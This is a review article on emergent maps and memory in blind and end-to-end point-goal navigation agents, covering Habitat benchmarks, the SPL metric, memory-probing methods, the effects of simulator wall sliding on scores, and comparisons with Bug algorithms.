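# Emergent maps and memory in blind and end-to-end navigation agents

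## Point-goal navigation and what it means for an agent to have a map

Point-goal navigation is a task for real or simulated robots. The robot starts somewhere in a building it has never been in, has no floor plan, and must reach a spot that it knows only as coordinates, such as five metres ahead and two to the left of where it began. Roboticists long used software that builds a map from sensor readings, estimates the robot's place on that map and plans a path across it. Around 2019, end-to-end agents began to outperform that software in simulation. These agents are neural networks that researchers train as a whole to turn sensor readings into movements, with no separate part for mapping or planning. Some are blind and sense only their own position and heading, yet the best of these still reach most goals. Researchers have since examined the memory of such agents to learn whether a map forms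 there without anyone having designed one, and how much of the agents' success requires a map.

### The task and its sensors

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gave point-goal navigation its standard definition, on behalf of a working group that wanted to end the use of incompatible tests. The paper separates the task from navigating to an object, such as a refrigerator, or to a type of room, such as a kitchen, both of which require some knowledge of what the goal looks like. Navigating to a point doesn't require that knowledge, and in an empty space the agent would only have to turn towards the point and walk, but walls and furniture make the task difficult.

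Many of the experiments run in Habitat, a simulator that Savva, Kadian and colleagues introduced in *Habitat* (2019). Its buildings are three-dimensional scans of real homes and offices, mostly from two collections called Gibson and Matterport3D. The agent is an upright cylinder, 0.2 m across and 1.5 m tall, with four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, and stop. The standard setting adds no noise, so a turn is always exactly 10°. A forward step covers the full 0.25 m unless the agent hits an obstacle, in which case it may move only part of the way, stay where it is, or slide along the wall.

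Every agent in the standard setting has a GPS+Compass sensor, which gives its position and heading relative to where the episode began. The readings are free of error, which *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), a thesis on robot navigation, describes as the standard benchmark condition. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes the sensor in terms of egomotion, the change in position and heading from one step to the next, which the system adds up. Adding up one's own movements to track one's position is called path integration. The simulator does this perfectly for the agent, whereas animals have to do it themselves and accumulate errors along the way. At every step, the agent can subtract its position from the goal's coordinates to get the straight-line direction and distance to the goal, but the readings don't give the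 locations of walls it has not yet touched.

Savva and colleagues placed the start and goal on the same floor, between 1 and 30 m apart along the shortest walkable path. They discarded most episodes in which that path was less than 1.1 times the straight-line distance, because an agent can solve those by walking almost straight to the goal. In the Gibson buildings, this filter cut the share of such episodes from 37% to 10%, and without it every score looked inflated. They also tested agents in buildings that were not used for training. A network may start an episode with general expectations about houses, but any information it has about that particular house must come from the episode itself.

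### Success rate and SPL

An episode counts as a success only if the agent itself issues the stop action within 0.2 m of the goal. Anderson and colleagues insisted on a deliberate stop because an agent that merely passes over the goal may have no information that it has arrived. They also wanted distance measured along walkable paths, so that a point behind a wall does not count as near. Habitat's original rules allowed 500 actions per episode, and the 2023 study of blind agents allowed 2,000.

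The usual companion figure is SPL, short for success weighted by path length. For one episode,

$$\text{SPL} = S \cdot \frac{\ell}{\max(p, \ell)}$$

where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path and $p$ the length of the path the agent took. If the shortest path is 10 m and the agent walks 16 m and stops at the goal, the episode scores 10/16, or 0.625. If it walks the same 16 m and stops half a metre short, it scores 0. The maximum in the denominator covers the agent that halts just inside the 0.2 m margin and so walks slightly less than the full shortest path. (The appendix of the 2023 blind-agent paper prints a minimum there, which would give a perfect score to every successful detour; it is plainly a misprint.)

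The reported SPL is an average over all episodes, so agents that behave very differently can get the same score. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, an agent that reaches half its goals by perfect paths and an agent that reaches all of them by paths twice as long as necessary both score 0.5. SPL also measures paths only by their length in metres, so turning on the spot or pushing against a wall without moving doesn't lower the score. This benefits an agent that finds walls by bumping into them.

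### Memory and training

A network that responded only to its current readings would keep no trace of a wall it hit twenty steps ago. Navigation agents therefore usually contain a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. Write $m_t$ for that memory at step $t$ and $x_t$ for the current readings. The network is then an update rule,

$$m_t = F(m_{t-1}, x_t),$$

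and the agent picks its next action on the basis of $m_t$. At the start of an episode the memory is all zeros.

Two common forms of $F$ are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). An LSTM keeps two vectors, and the one that does most of the storing changes by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is a set of candidate new values. For each entry, $f_t$ gives the fraction of the old value to keep and $i_t$ gives the fraction of the new one to add, both between 0 and 1. The network computes all three from the current readings and its other vector, $h_{t-1}$. An entry with $f$ near 1 and $i$ near 0 can hold its value for hundreds of steps. A GRU does a similar job with a single vector. The blind agent of 2023 has three LSTM layers, each with two vectors of 512 numbers, so its entire record of a building is 3,072 numbers with no built-in spatial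 arrangement.

Training sets the weights, the numbers that define $F$, and they stay the same in every building afterwards. Only the memory changes during an episode, so any map of the current building would have to be stored there.

Researchers train these agents by reinforcement learning, without showing the network a correct path. The network tries actions, the simulator returns a number called the reward after each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable. Savva and colleagues rewarded each step with the number of metres by which it shortened the walking distance to the goal, minus 0.01 for the time spent, and added 10 for arriving. No term in this formula rewards the agent for having a map, but the simulator calculates walking distance from the full geometry of the building, so the reward depends on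 the floor plan during training. The agent receives no reward during testing.

### Near-shortest paths without a mapping module

In 2018 Anderson and colleagues thought point-goal navigation in cluttered, unexplored buildings was beyond existing systems, and expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good result. About a year later, in *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained agents for 2.5 billion steps, or 80 years at one step per second. The best agent, which had a depth camera and the GPS+Compass sensor, came within 3 to 5% of the shortest path in buildings it had never entered, which leaves almost no room for wrong turns or dead ends. It was an image-processing network feeding a two-layer LSTM, with no grid, list of walls or planner.

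The network's developers suspected that it had learned the regularities of indoor floor plans. If so, it might need to remember very little, because it could combine the camera's view ahead with statistical expectations about how apartments and offices continue beyond it. But the LSTM might equally have learned to store something that deserves to be called a map, and a high SPL is consistent with either explanation.

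### What counts as a map

Suppose an agent enters by a front door, walks down a hall into a study with no other exit, comes back out, and then follows two sides of a large living room to reach the kitchen. If we put it back at the front door and send it to the kitchen again, its route will depend on what it stored on the first trip.

If the agent stored a list of turns, it will repeat the whole walk, including the part through the study, and a closed door along the way will stop it. Psychologists call this route knowledge. Chrastil and Warren (2020) define a route as a series of associations between places and actions, such as "at this corner, go left."

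A graph of places holds more. It consists of points, such as the hall, the study and the corner of the living room, and the links the agent has found between them. An agent with a graph can leave out the study, because no link leads onward from it, and can combine links in an order it has never tried. It has no basis for crossing the living room diagonally, since no link runs there. Warren (2019), in *Non-Euclidean Navigation*, gives the familiar example of the London Underground map, which is excellent for planning a journey but badly distorts the city's layout. Warren argues that human spatial knowledge is mostly a labelled graph, one with rough lengths on the links and rough angles at the junctions. Someone with a labelled graph can add up the legs and guess at a shortcut, but the guess will often be inaccurate because the lengths and angles need not fit together into one consistent layout.

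A metric occupancy map is that consistent plan in the form robot software usually uses, a grid seen from above with each cell marked as free to walk on or not. *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) describes a system that keeps an explicit map of this kind, with notes on the places the robot has visited, and uses it to find walkable routes to several goals in turn. An agent whose memory held the same information could cut across the living room if it had recorded or inferred that the middle of the room was free.

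The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948 to explain the behaviour of rats in mazes. He distinguished a narrow strip map, which is little more than a route to the food, from a comprehensive map of the surroundings, which would let the animal take new routes. The best-known evidence came from rats that had learned a roundabout path to a food box. When the experimenters blocked that path and offered a fan of twelve alleys, 36% of the rats chose the one that led most directly to where the food had been. Warren points out that a lamp marked the food box throughout, which later accounts seldom mention, so the rats could have been heading for the lamp.

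An agent with a GPS+Compass sensor can always find the direction to its goal by subtracting its own position from the goal's. Heading straight for the goal over ground it has never crossed is therefore not evidence that it has a map. Better evidence would be a path that avoids an obstacle still out of sensing range, if the agent could have learned of the obstacle only earlier in the episode. A comparison between two agents that have the same sensors and differ only in what their memories contain would also be better evidence.

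O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), summarising their book on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, made Tolman's idea much stricter. They defined a cognitive map as a set of place representations connected by the distances and directions between them, in a frame of reference that stays fixed as the animal moves. An animal can use this map to locate itself and to travel between places by any available route. They contrasted this with two simpler strategies, approaching a landmark and making a fixed turn at a cue. In the example above, an animal with such a map could find the kitchen even if someone carried it to an unidentified corner of the house. Researchers cannot run that test on an agent while the GPS+Compass sensor is supplying its position.

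In the blind-agent paper, Wijmans and colleagues accept that their findings do not meet the strict definition, which they take to also involve particular kinds of brain cell. They use "map" for any spatial representation of the environment that makes behaviour such as shortcuts possible. This definition is reasonable but weak, since a labelled graph would meet it. They nevertheless return to the term "cognitive maps" in their closing discussion.

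### Decoding, ablation and transplants

Unlike a rat's brain, an artificial agent's memory can be inspected completely. The 3,072 numbers in that memory are hard to interpret, and researchers have three main ways to do it.

To decode an agent's memory, researchers freeze the agent, record its memory at many moments together with a fact from the simulator, such as which floor cells are free, and train a second network, the decoder, to predict the fact from the memory. If the decoder succeeds in buildings that neither network was trained on, the memory carries information about the fact. This does not show that the agent uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, notes that a network can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

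A powerful decoder may also compute much of the map itself instead of reading it from the agent's memory. The memory receives position readings at every step, so even a network with random weights will hold some scrambled trace of the agent's path, and anywhere the agent has walked is free floor. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which decoders extracted significant information from random features alone. Researchers therefore use an untrained-memory control. They take a network with random weights along the same path, train a decoder on its memory too, and attribute only the difference in results to the agent's training. Decoders also learn what houses are generally like. Giving the decoder the memory from an unrelated episode shows how well it can do with that general knowledge alone.

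*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on language models, sets out the general rule that a decoder's failure to find information is weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that this type of decoder cannot extract.

Ablation is a more direct test of whether an agent uses its memory. Researchers erase part of the memory and check whether the agent performs worse. If its success rate collapses when everything older than fifty steps is erased, the agent apparently needed some of that older information. But the network may never have encountered a partly erased memory in training, and it may fail for that reason alone. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own test, which limits a trained blind agent to its most recent readings, and they also trained agents under such a limit from the beginning.

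An ablation that doesn't hurt performance is ambiguous too. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that several components can each be enough to flip a decision while removing any one of them changes nothing. If an agent's memory stored the same wall twice, removing either copy would likewise change nothing. Later stages of a network can also compensate for damage to earlier ones, which *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls self-repair.

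Transplanting memory is a form of activation patching, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines as substituting some of a network's internal activity into or out of another run. One agent walks to its goal, and researchers copy its final memory into a second agent, the probe agent, whose memory would otherwise start as zeros. If the probe agent then finds a shorter path than an agent that starts with an empty memory, the copied memory contained useful information about that building. This result is stronger than a decoder can give because it shows that the copied memory was sufficient to improve navigation.

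The probe experiment still doesn't show how the first agent navigated. Wijmans and colleagues train their probe agents to exploit the memories they receive, so a probe agent is in one respect a decoder whose output is movement, and it can learn to use information that the first agent stored but never used. A transplant also transfers everything in the memory at once, including information about walls, past positions, the goal's location and the final heading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists the joint transfer of correlated variables among the main risks of patching, and recommends combining patching with ablation, tests on new cases and control transplants of unrelated states. For a claim about maps, the natural control would be a memory from a different building, which would contain the same general navigation habits but information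 about the wrong walls.

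## How much of the task can be done without seeing

Researchers can use an agent with no camera to test how much a benchmark requires vision. If that agent scores nearly as well as one with a camera, a good score on the benchmark is weak evidence of good vision.

The simplest blind agents do not learn. Savva and colleagues programmed a goal-follower that turns until it faces within 15° of the goal, walks forward, and stops once it is within 0.2 m. It reached 23% of its goals in the Gibson test buildings (SPL 0.23) and 12% in the larger Matterport3D buildings (SPL 0.12). Success rate and SPL match because the goal-follower, which cannot back out of a corner, succeeds only when it can take an almost straight path to the goal. An agent that moved at random reached 3% of the Gibson goals.

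### The blind agents of 2019

Savva and colleagues then trained a blind network with a GRU memory for 75 million steps. It reached 62% of the Gibson test goals, with an SPL of 0.42. They also ran a conventional robot program that had colour and depth cameras and built a map as it went, and it also reached 62% of the goals, but by shorter paths (SPL 0.51). A trained agent with a colour camera did hardly better than the blind one, and only a depth camera made a large difference.

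Colour vision seems to add almost nothing to performance in these results. Savva and colleagues suspected that training was the problem, because homes look so different from one another that a network can easily overfit to the ones it was trained in. Even after they extended training to 800 million steps, the colour agent led the blind agent by only 0.06 SPL on Gibson.

The lead grew in *DD-PPO* (Wijmans et al.), which used a much larger image network, more training buildings and billions of steps. The table gives both sets of results, and its last column divides SPL by the success rate. Failed episodes add nothing to SPL, so this ratio is the average path efficiency over successful episodes.

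| Study and episodes | Agent | Success rate | SPL | Efficiency when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savva and colleagues, Gibson test | Goal-follower | 0.23 | 0.23 | about 1 |
| | Blind | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| | Colour camera | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| | Depth camera | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Wijmans and colleagues, Gibson validation | Blind | 0.973 | 0.729 | 0.75 |
| | Colour camera | 0.991 | 0.929 | 0.94 |
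| | Depth camera | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.97 |

In the later study, the blind agent fails in fewer than 3 episodes out of 100, and adding a depth camera prevents most of those failures. The agents differ much more in path length. When the blind agent reaches the goal, it has walked at least a third further than necessary on average, compared with about 3% further for the depth agent. On the separate test episodes, the blind agent does somewhat worse, with 94.7% success and an SPL of 0.676.

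Wijmans and colleagues also cite an older hand-designed agent that uses a depth camera to build a map and plans on it. It reached 97.6% of the validation goals, almost the same as the blind agent, but had a higher SPL of 0.92. Comparing only success rates would therefore miss almost all the benefit of the camera, map and planner.

The blind success rate rose from 62% to about 95% in similar test buildings without any new sensor, so the earlier figure reflected the limits of that network and its training. A blind score is always a lower bound on what an agent could do without sight. The colour agent's score was also a lower bound, so the 2019 comparison was misleading.

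### Short and long journeys

The shortest path in a Gibson validation episode averages 6.5 m and is usually between 2 and 12 m. Wijmans and colleagues split their results by this distance and found that the blind agent did well on short journeys, which mostly involve turning to face the goal and walking straight. For goals 20 to 25 m away, its SPL fell to about 0.3, while the depth agent's stayed at about 0.95. The trends were similar on two further sets of episodes, one with longer journeys and one with more obstacles in the way.

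The average hides this because long journeys are rare. To take invented numbers, if 95 episodes in 100 were short and scored 0.75, and the other five scored 0.3, the average would be 0.73. If the five long ones scored zero, it would still be 0.71. A blind agent's average SPL therefore shows very little about how it does on long journeys, and the same agent would look different on a benchmark with larger buildings. In 2019 the blind agent of Savva and colleagues reached only 35% of the goals in Matterport3D, where the average shortest path in the test episodes is 13.2 m.

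An SPL of 0.3 at long range reflects failures and detours, and the limit on actions affects both. The benchmark allowed 500 actions. A goal 22 m away takes at least 88 forward steps, so an agent that walks three times the necessary distance needs 264, plus nine actions for every right-angle turn. A slow blind search that would have reached the goal can therefore run out of actions and count as a failure. The low score shows that a blind agent can't reach distant goals quickly, but it might still reach them with more actions.

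The depth agent's high scores also hide some errors. On a 10 m journey, an agent can travel an extra metre and lose less than a tenth of its SPL. In the set of longer episodes, 54% of the depth agent's paths were not near-perfect. Those paths averaged an SPL of 0.85, even though 99% of them ended at the goal. On some, the agent took wrong turns and backtracked.

### Do the agents exploit regular floor plans?

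Wijmans and colleagues suspected that sighted agents rely on regular floor plans, and used the blind agent as an "admittedly imperfect" test. Because a blind agent can't see the building, any success beyond chance might come from expectations about layout. They concluded that regular floor plans explain part of the performance on short journeys, but that on long ones the depth agent relies overwhelmingly on its camera.

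The test can mislead at both short and long range. A blind agent may do well at short range for reasons that have little to do with floor plans, such as a general habit of following a wall until the way is clear. It may do badly at long range because it cannot apply the expectations it has. A rule like "corridors lead to more rooms than bathrooms do" helps only an agent that can tell a corridor from a bathroom. A sighted agent could therefore depend heavily on such rules over long distances even if a blind agent fails there.

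Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, wrote a program that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets. They made it unrealistically good at this by giving it the true map and having it always take the shorter way round and never get stuck. It scored an SPL of 0.46 on the Gibson validation episodes, and 0.05 on those longer than 10 m. The trained blind agent scored 0.729, which suggests that it had learned more than this simple rule. But the comparison is loose, because Kadian and colleagues used a wider robot, coarser turns and a stricter collision rule. Under those conditions, even their trained depth agent scored only 0.59 overall and 0.23 beyond 10 m.

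*To Learn or Not to Learn* (Kojima and Deng, 2019) looked more directly at whether agents use regularities. It measured the ambiguity of each journey by running an idealised explorer on the true floor plan. The explorer sees everything in its line of sight but has no expectations about the rest, so it goes to a random point on the edge of what it has seen and repeats this until the goal is in view. The ambiguity score is the explorer's typical number of actions divided by the number on the best path. Ambiguity should hinder an agent with good expectations about buildings less than one without them.

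In one simulator, the SPL of a hand-built mapping agent fell as ambiguity rose (a correlation of −0.45), while that of a reinforcement-learning agent called UNREAL did not (+0.13). In a second simulator, the correlations were −0.19 for the mapping agent and −0.01 for a network with built-in mapping and planning parts. These results fit the floor-plan hypothesis, but the first comparison is weak evidence for it. UNREAL reached only 18% of the goals in those houses, and about 65% of its forward moves ended in a collision. An agent that fails mostly by colliding with furniture will show little sensitivity to ambiguity, whatever it has learned about houses. The second comparison doesn't have that problem, but the difference is small. The hypothesis is still plausible but has not been decisively tested. A better test would put trained agents in buildings with familiar-looking rooms but unusual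 layouts.

### Taking away position instead of sight

Wijmans and colleagues also trained an agent with a colour camera but no GPS+Compass sensor. Its SPL was 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion, far below the 0.729 of the blind agent that had the sensor.

The agent in this experiment receives the goal's coordinates only once, at the start. From then on it has to work out from the images how far it has moved and turned, or it loses track of where the goal is. It also has to stop within 0.2 m of the goal, which nothing in the room marks. Small errors in these estimates add up over a journey of sixty actions, so an agent can avoid every obstacle, walk to roughly the right place and still fail. The camera images contain most of the information needed for path integration, but the reward was apparently too weak a signal for the network to learn to extract it.

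Later work supports this reading. In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) studied a harder version of the task with noisy cameras and noisy movement. With exact localisation, their agent reached 99.8% of the validation goals, so noise alone barely reduced success. They then replaced the exact readings with visual odometry, using a second network to compare each pair of successive images and estimate the agent's movement between them. A basic version gave 64% success. Success rose to 96% and SPL to 0.77 after they gave the odometry network the action just taken, trained a larger version on 5 million image pairs, and averaged its predictions over mirrored and reversed copies of each pair. Under the same noise, a planner with the true map reached an SPL of only 0.84.

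These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.15 of 2019. The newer agent had a depth camera as well as a colour one, and an episode counted as a success if the agent ended within 0.36 m of the goal. The agent was also no longer fully end-to-end, since Partsey and colleagues trained the odometry network separately, on true egomotion from the simulator. It also transferred poorly. In Matterport3D buildings, success fell to 79%, against 94% with exact localisation. On a real robot, without adaptation, the agent succeeded in one episode out of nine. It covered 92% of the distance to the goal on average, and stopping at the right spot seemed to be the hardest part.

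In point-goal navigation, a camera shows the agent where the obstacles are and lets it track its own movement. The standard benchmark supplies the movement information directly to every agent, and the blind agent's high score depends on it.

### How the simulator helps a blind agent

Exact movement also helps. Because an unobstructed step always covers the same distance, a blind agent can detect contact when its position reading changes by less than it should. With noisy movement, a short step could be due to a wall or just to the noise. The agents that Partsey and colleagues tested under noise all had cameras, so their 99.8% result doesn't show how well a blind agent would cope.

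Sliding along walls, which the original Habitat simulator allows, may matter more. Kadian and colleagues found that trained agents exploited it, whereas a real robot stops when its bumper touches something. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, and when an agent slid around a corner, that line could pass through the wall. Some agents' measured paths were therefore shorter than the supposedly shortest one.

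To find out how much this distorted the scores, Kadian and colleagues tested nine trained agents on a robot in a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles and in a simulated scan of the same room. With the simulator set up as in the 2019 Habitat competition, nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, and it rose to 0.84 with sliding switched off. In the Gibson buildings, switching sliding off lowered the SPL of the three agents trained with it from 0.56–0.66 to 0.32–0.36. The SPL of the six agents trained without sliding fell by 0.09 to 0.25.

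All nine agents had cameras or depth estimates, so we can only infer the loss for a blind agent. It would probably be larger, because an agent that finds its way by touch gains most from a rule that lets it make progress when it collides. Savva and colleagues counted collisions in successful episodes and found by far the most among blind agents, which hugged the walls.

Sliding also affects what agents learn. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) studied a related task in which the agent receives a photograph taken at the goal instead of coordinates. One simple agent reached 83.2% of its goals when trained and tested with sliding, and 44.6% when trained and tested without it. An agent whose image network had first learned to compare camera positions fell only from 90.5% to 81.7%. A variant of the simple agent scored 31.7% when trained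 and tested without sliding. When it was trained with sliding and tested without it, it scored 54.6%, and some further training without sliding raised this to 65.7%. Much of the original loss therefore came from training, because agents that got stuck on walls rarely reached the goal and so had little chance to learn what to do there.

The same could happen to a blind agent. If its success collapsed when researchers switched sliding off, the task might have become impossible without sight, or the agent might only have become harder to train. Before concluding that the task was impossible, they would need to try the second remedy, training with sliding first and then without it.

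### Blind tests in other tasks

Researchers have used the same check on tasks that combine moving with language. In embodied question answering, an agent in a house is given a question about an object there and has to find the object and answer. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) reports that programs given only the question beat or closely matched the existing agents, because a question's wording often reveals the likely answer. In *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), the question-only program had the best answer accuracy of all the methods compared, but its navigation was no better than random.

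This blind success differs from the one in point-goal navigation. The question-only program never solves the intended problem. It scores well because the dataset's questions are flawed and can be answered without navigating. A blind point-goal agent still has to get past the walls of a building it has never entered, and its success shows that position readings and contact carry more information about a building than one might expect.

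*Shifting the Baseline* (2018) extends the idea to visual navigation as well as question answering by scoring agents that receive only one kind of input. For an agent that follows written directions, such a baseline measures how predictable the routes are. An agent without a camera can use the words "walk past the piano" only if people who write such directions tend to describe similar routes.

When an agent must search for a type of object, the GPS+Compass sensor no longer gives the goal's location. *Simple but Effective* (Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues, 2021) reports that DD-PPO, which had come close to perfect scores in point-goal navigation, scored an SPL of 0.00 in the 2021 Habitat object-search competition, even with colour and depth cameras. The paper also tests the effect of replacing an image network trained on labelled photographs with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned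 images. After 250 million steps of training on each task, the agents with CLIP succeeded more often, with success rising from 94% to 97% in point-goal navigation and from 13% to 18% in object search. Relative to the starting rates, the gain in object search was more than ten times as large. The paper tests no blind agent, but a blind agent could only wander and guess when to stop.

The image-goal experiments of Monaci and colleagues come closer to a blind test on a recent benchmark. Some of their agents processed the current view and the goal photograph separately and combined the results only at the end, which made the two images hard to compare. These agents reached between 7% and 14% of their goals, even though anywhere within a metre of the goal counted as a success. They could see walls and furniture but lacked the direction to the goal, which every point-goal agent gets from its sensor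 at each step.

### What follows from a high blind score

The blind agent of 2020 showed that an agent can reach most goals at moderate distances in scanned homes without sensing any obstacle before touching it. A success rate of 97% or even 99% on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a sighted agent perceives the layout of a building. Claims about vision need to be based on path length, preferably over long journeys, and on comparison with a blind agent trained equally thoroughly.

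The task still depends on perception. The GPS+Compass sensor provides position information that real robots have to get by sensing their surroundings. In their laboratory, Kadian and colleagues measured position errors of about 40 cm with wheel and motion sensors alone, twice the distance that counts as success. They reduced the error to 7 cm only by adding a laser scanner that recognised the walls. A robot that couldn't sense its surroundings at all would often miss the goal even in an empty room. The simulated blind agent also detects walls through contact, which is a crude form of perception.

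A blind agent's success also doesn't show that sighted agents ignore their cameras, because sight may be essential to one agent's method even if another can do without it. The depth agent's paths are too short for it to be finding walls by bumping into them, so it must navigate differently from the blind agent.

There is also a limit to how short a blind agent's paths can get, however much it trains. For example, an agent might meet the middle of an 8 m wide wall with a gap at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. A sighted agent looks both ways and takes the correct route, which is 10 m long from there, but a blind agent has to guess. Half the time it guesses wrong and walks 4 m to the closed end and 4 m back before taking the correct route, for a total of 18 m and an efficiency of 0.56. Its average efficiency is 0.78, which it could improve only if builders placed gaps with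 some regularity.

Its success rate in the same example can still be 100% if it doesn't return to the closed end after leaving it. It could avoid that by following a fixed rule, such as always keeping the wall on the same side, or by storing in memory which end was closed.

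## How a blind agent finds its way: wall-following and collision detection

A blind agent needs almost no memory of the building if it always keeps the wall on the same side, and much more if it records dead ends. Wijmans and colleagues built neither method into the agent they trained in 2023, but it learned to follow walls for most of each episode. Its memory also registers collisions, even though it has no contact sensor.

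### The agent and its training

The network receives five inputs at each step. Three are the goal's coordinates, the agent's position and its heading, all relative to the start. The fourth is the action it has just taken. The fifth is a near-goal indicator,

$$\min(\lVert g - p_t \rVert,\ 0.5),$$

where $g$ is the goal and $p_t$ the agent's position. This is the straight-line distance to the goal in metres, capped at 0.5, so it stays constant until the agent is within half a metre and then falls towards zero. Wijmans and colleagues added it because agents without it did not learn to stop reliably. The indicator contains no information about walls, and the network could in principle calculate it from the other inputs. But success requires a deliberate stop, so the agent's success rate depends partly on this hand-made aid.

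A separate small layer converts each input into 32 numbers, and the resulting 160 numbers feed an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. A final layer turns the LSTM's output into a probability for each of the four actions and an estimate of future reward that the training algorithm uses.

If $d_t$ is the walking distance to the goal at step $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 2.5 \cdot S & \text{if the action is stop} \\ d_t - d_{t+1} - 0.001 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

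where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An unobstructed step along the shortest path earns 0.249, and a step directly away from the goal costs 0.251.

When we add these rewards up over an episode with $T$ moves before the stop, the intermediate distances cancel:

$$\sum_t r_t = d_0 - d_T + 2.5\,S - 0.001\,T.$$

An agent loses some reward when it walks into a dead end and regains it when it walks back out, so a detour lowers the total reward by only 0.001 per move. On a 10 m journey that ends exactly at the goal, an agent that needs 60 moves collects 12.44 and one that needs 160 collects 12.34. Most of the incentive to take short paths comes from discounting, a standard part of the training algorithm that makes later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, so a delay of 100 steps reduces the 2.5 reward for arriving to about 0.92. The agent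 therefore benefits from arriving quickly, but a slow search that succeeds is still worth much more than giving up.

Wijmans and colleagues trained the agent in 483 buildings, 411 from Gibson and 72 from Matterport3D. They ran 256 copies in parallel and trained for about 2 billion steps, until performance levelled off. They then tested it on 1,008 episodes created by Savva and colleagues in 2019, 56 in each of 18 Matterport3D buildings not used in training.

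### Success and path length

The 2023 agent reached 95.1% of the goals (±1.3 points), with an SPL of 0.629 (±0.016). The blind agent of 2019 reached 35% of the same goals, but it was allowed only a quarter as many actions. Dividing the 2023 agent's SPL by its success rate gives 0.66, so its successful paths were on average at least 50% longer than necessary.

For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues cite a depth-camera agent from *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)* (Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2021), which presented a new collection of 1,000 scanned buildings and trained agents on it for 1.5 billion steps each. The table shows how these agents did on the Matterport3D test episodes.

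| Agent | Training buildings | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind (Wijmans and colleagues) | 411 Gibson, 72 Matterport3D | 95.1% | 0.629 |
| Depth camera (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | 800 HM3D | 94% | 0.83 |
| Colour camera (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | 800 HM3D | 85% | 0.71 |

The depth agent's 94% is within the blind agent's margin of error, so the two succeed about equally often, but the depth agent's paths are much shorter. The comparison is only approximate because the agents trained in different buildings. The blind agent's included 72 from Matterport3D, while the depth agent's included none. The choice of buildings affects the result. In *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)*, depth agents trained only on Gibson or only on Matterport3D reached 90% and 89% of the goals, respectively, both with an SPL of 0.80. A fairer test would train a depth agent on the blind agent's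 483 buildings.

Surprisingly, the blind agent reached more goals than the colour agent, which had the same position readings and could also see. The camera may have hurt performance, because a network can overfit to the look of its training buildings, whereas position and heading readings work the same way everywhere. The blind agent may also have been allowed more actions, since Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the 2019 version of the task, which originally had the lower limit.

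### Bug algorithms

An SPL of 0.629 is poor for an agent with a camera, but a blind agent needs a different standard of comparison. Wijmans and colleagues used Bug algorithms, a family of simple navigation rules for robots that can track their own position but detect obstacles only by touch. McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls (2018) trace these algorithms back to maze-solving rules in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation*.

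The simplest, called Com for "common sense", heads for the goal, follows the edge of any obstacle it meets, and leaves the edge as soon as the way towards the goal is free. This works in many buildings, but in some layouts the robot can never reach the goal. Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov, who described Com in the 1980s, therefore proposed two safer rules. Under Bug1, the robot walks all the way round each obstacle, records the point on its edge that is closest to the goal, returns to that point and leaves from there. Bug2 avoids the full circuit:

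1. Draw a straight line from the start to the goal, and walk along it.
2. On hitting an obstacle, record the point of contact and follow the obstacle's edge, always turning the same way.
3. On meeting the line again at a point closer to the goal than the point of contact, leave the edge and walk along the line.
4. Repeat until the goal is reached.

McGuire and colleagues give the longest path each rule can produce. If $D$ is the straight-line distance from start to goal and $p_i$ is the distance round the $i$-th obstacle, then

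$$P_{\text{Bug1}} \le D + 1.5\sum_i p_i, \qquad P_{\text{Bug2}} \le D + \sum_i p_i.$$

The limit for Bug2 holds when the line enters and leaves each obstacle only once. With a goal 10 m away and one obstacle with a 12 m perimeter, Bug1 walks at most 28 m and Bug2 at most 22 m. But in a house, the walls of neighbouring rooms are usually joined through the door frames, so the edge of a single obstacle can run through every room on the floor. A robot that follows this edge may visit most of the rooms.

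Bug2 needs to store only the line and the last point of contact, but given exact position readings and enough time, it will reach any reachable goal. A high success rate is therefore not evidence that an agent has a map.

The path's length depends heavily on whether the robot turns left or right at each wall. Some later versions choose by the angle at which the robot hits the wall, and others alternate between left and right. McGuire and colleagues show layouts in which each of these rules leads to a long detour, and conclude that a generally good rule is hard to find because the best direction depends on the building.

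Wijmans and colleagues removed this difficulty by testing a "clairvoyant" Bug, which is told whether left or right is better. It reached every goal with an SPL of 0.46, so its paths were on average more than twice as long as necessary. The trained agent scored 0.629 without that information, even though its failures lowered its SPL.

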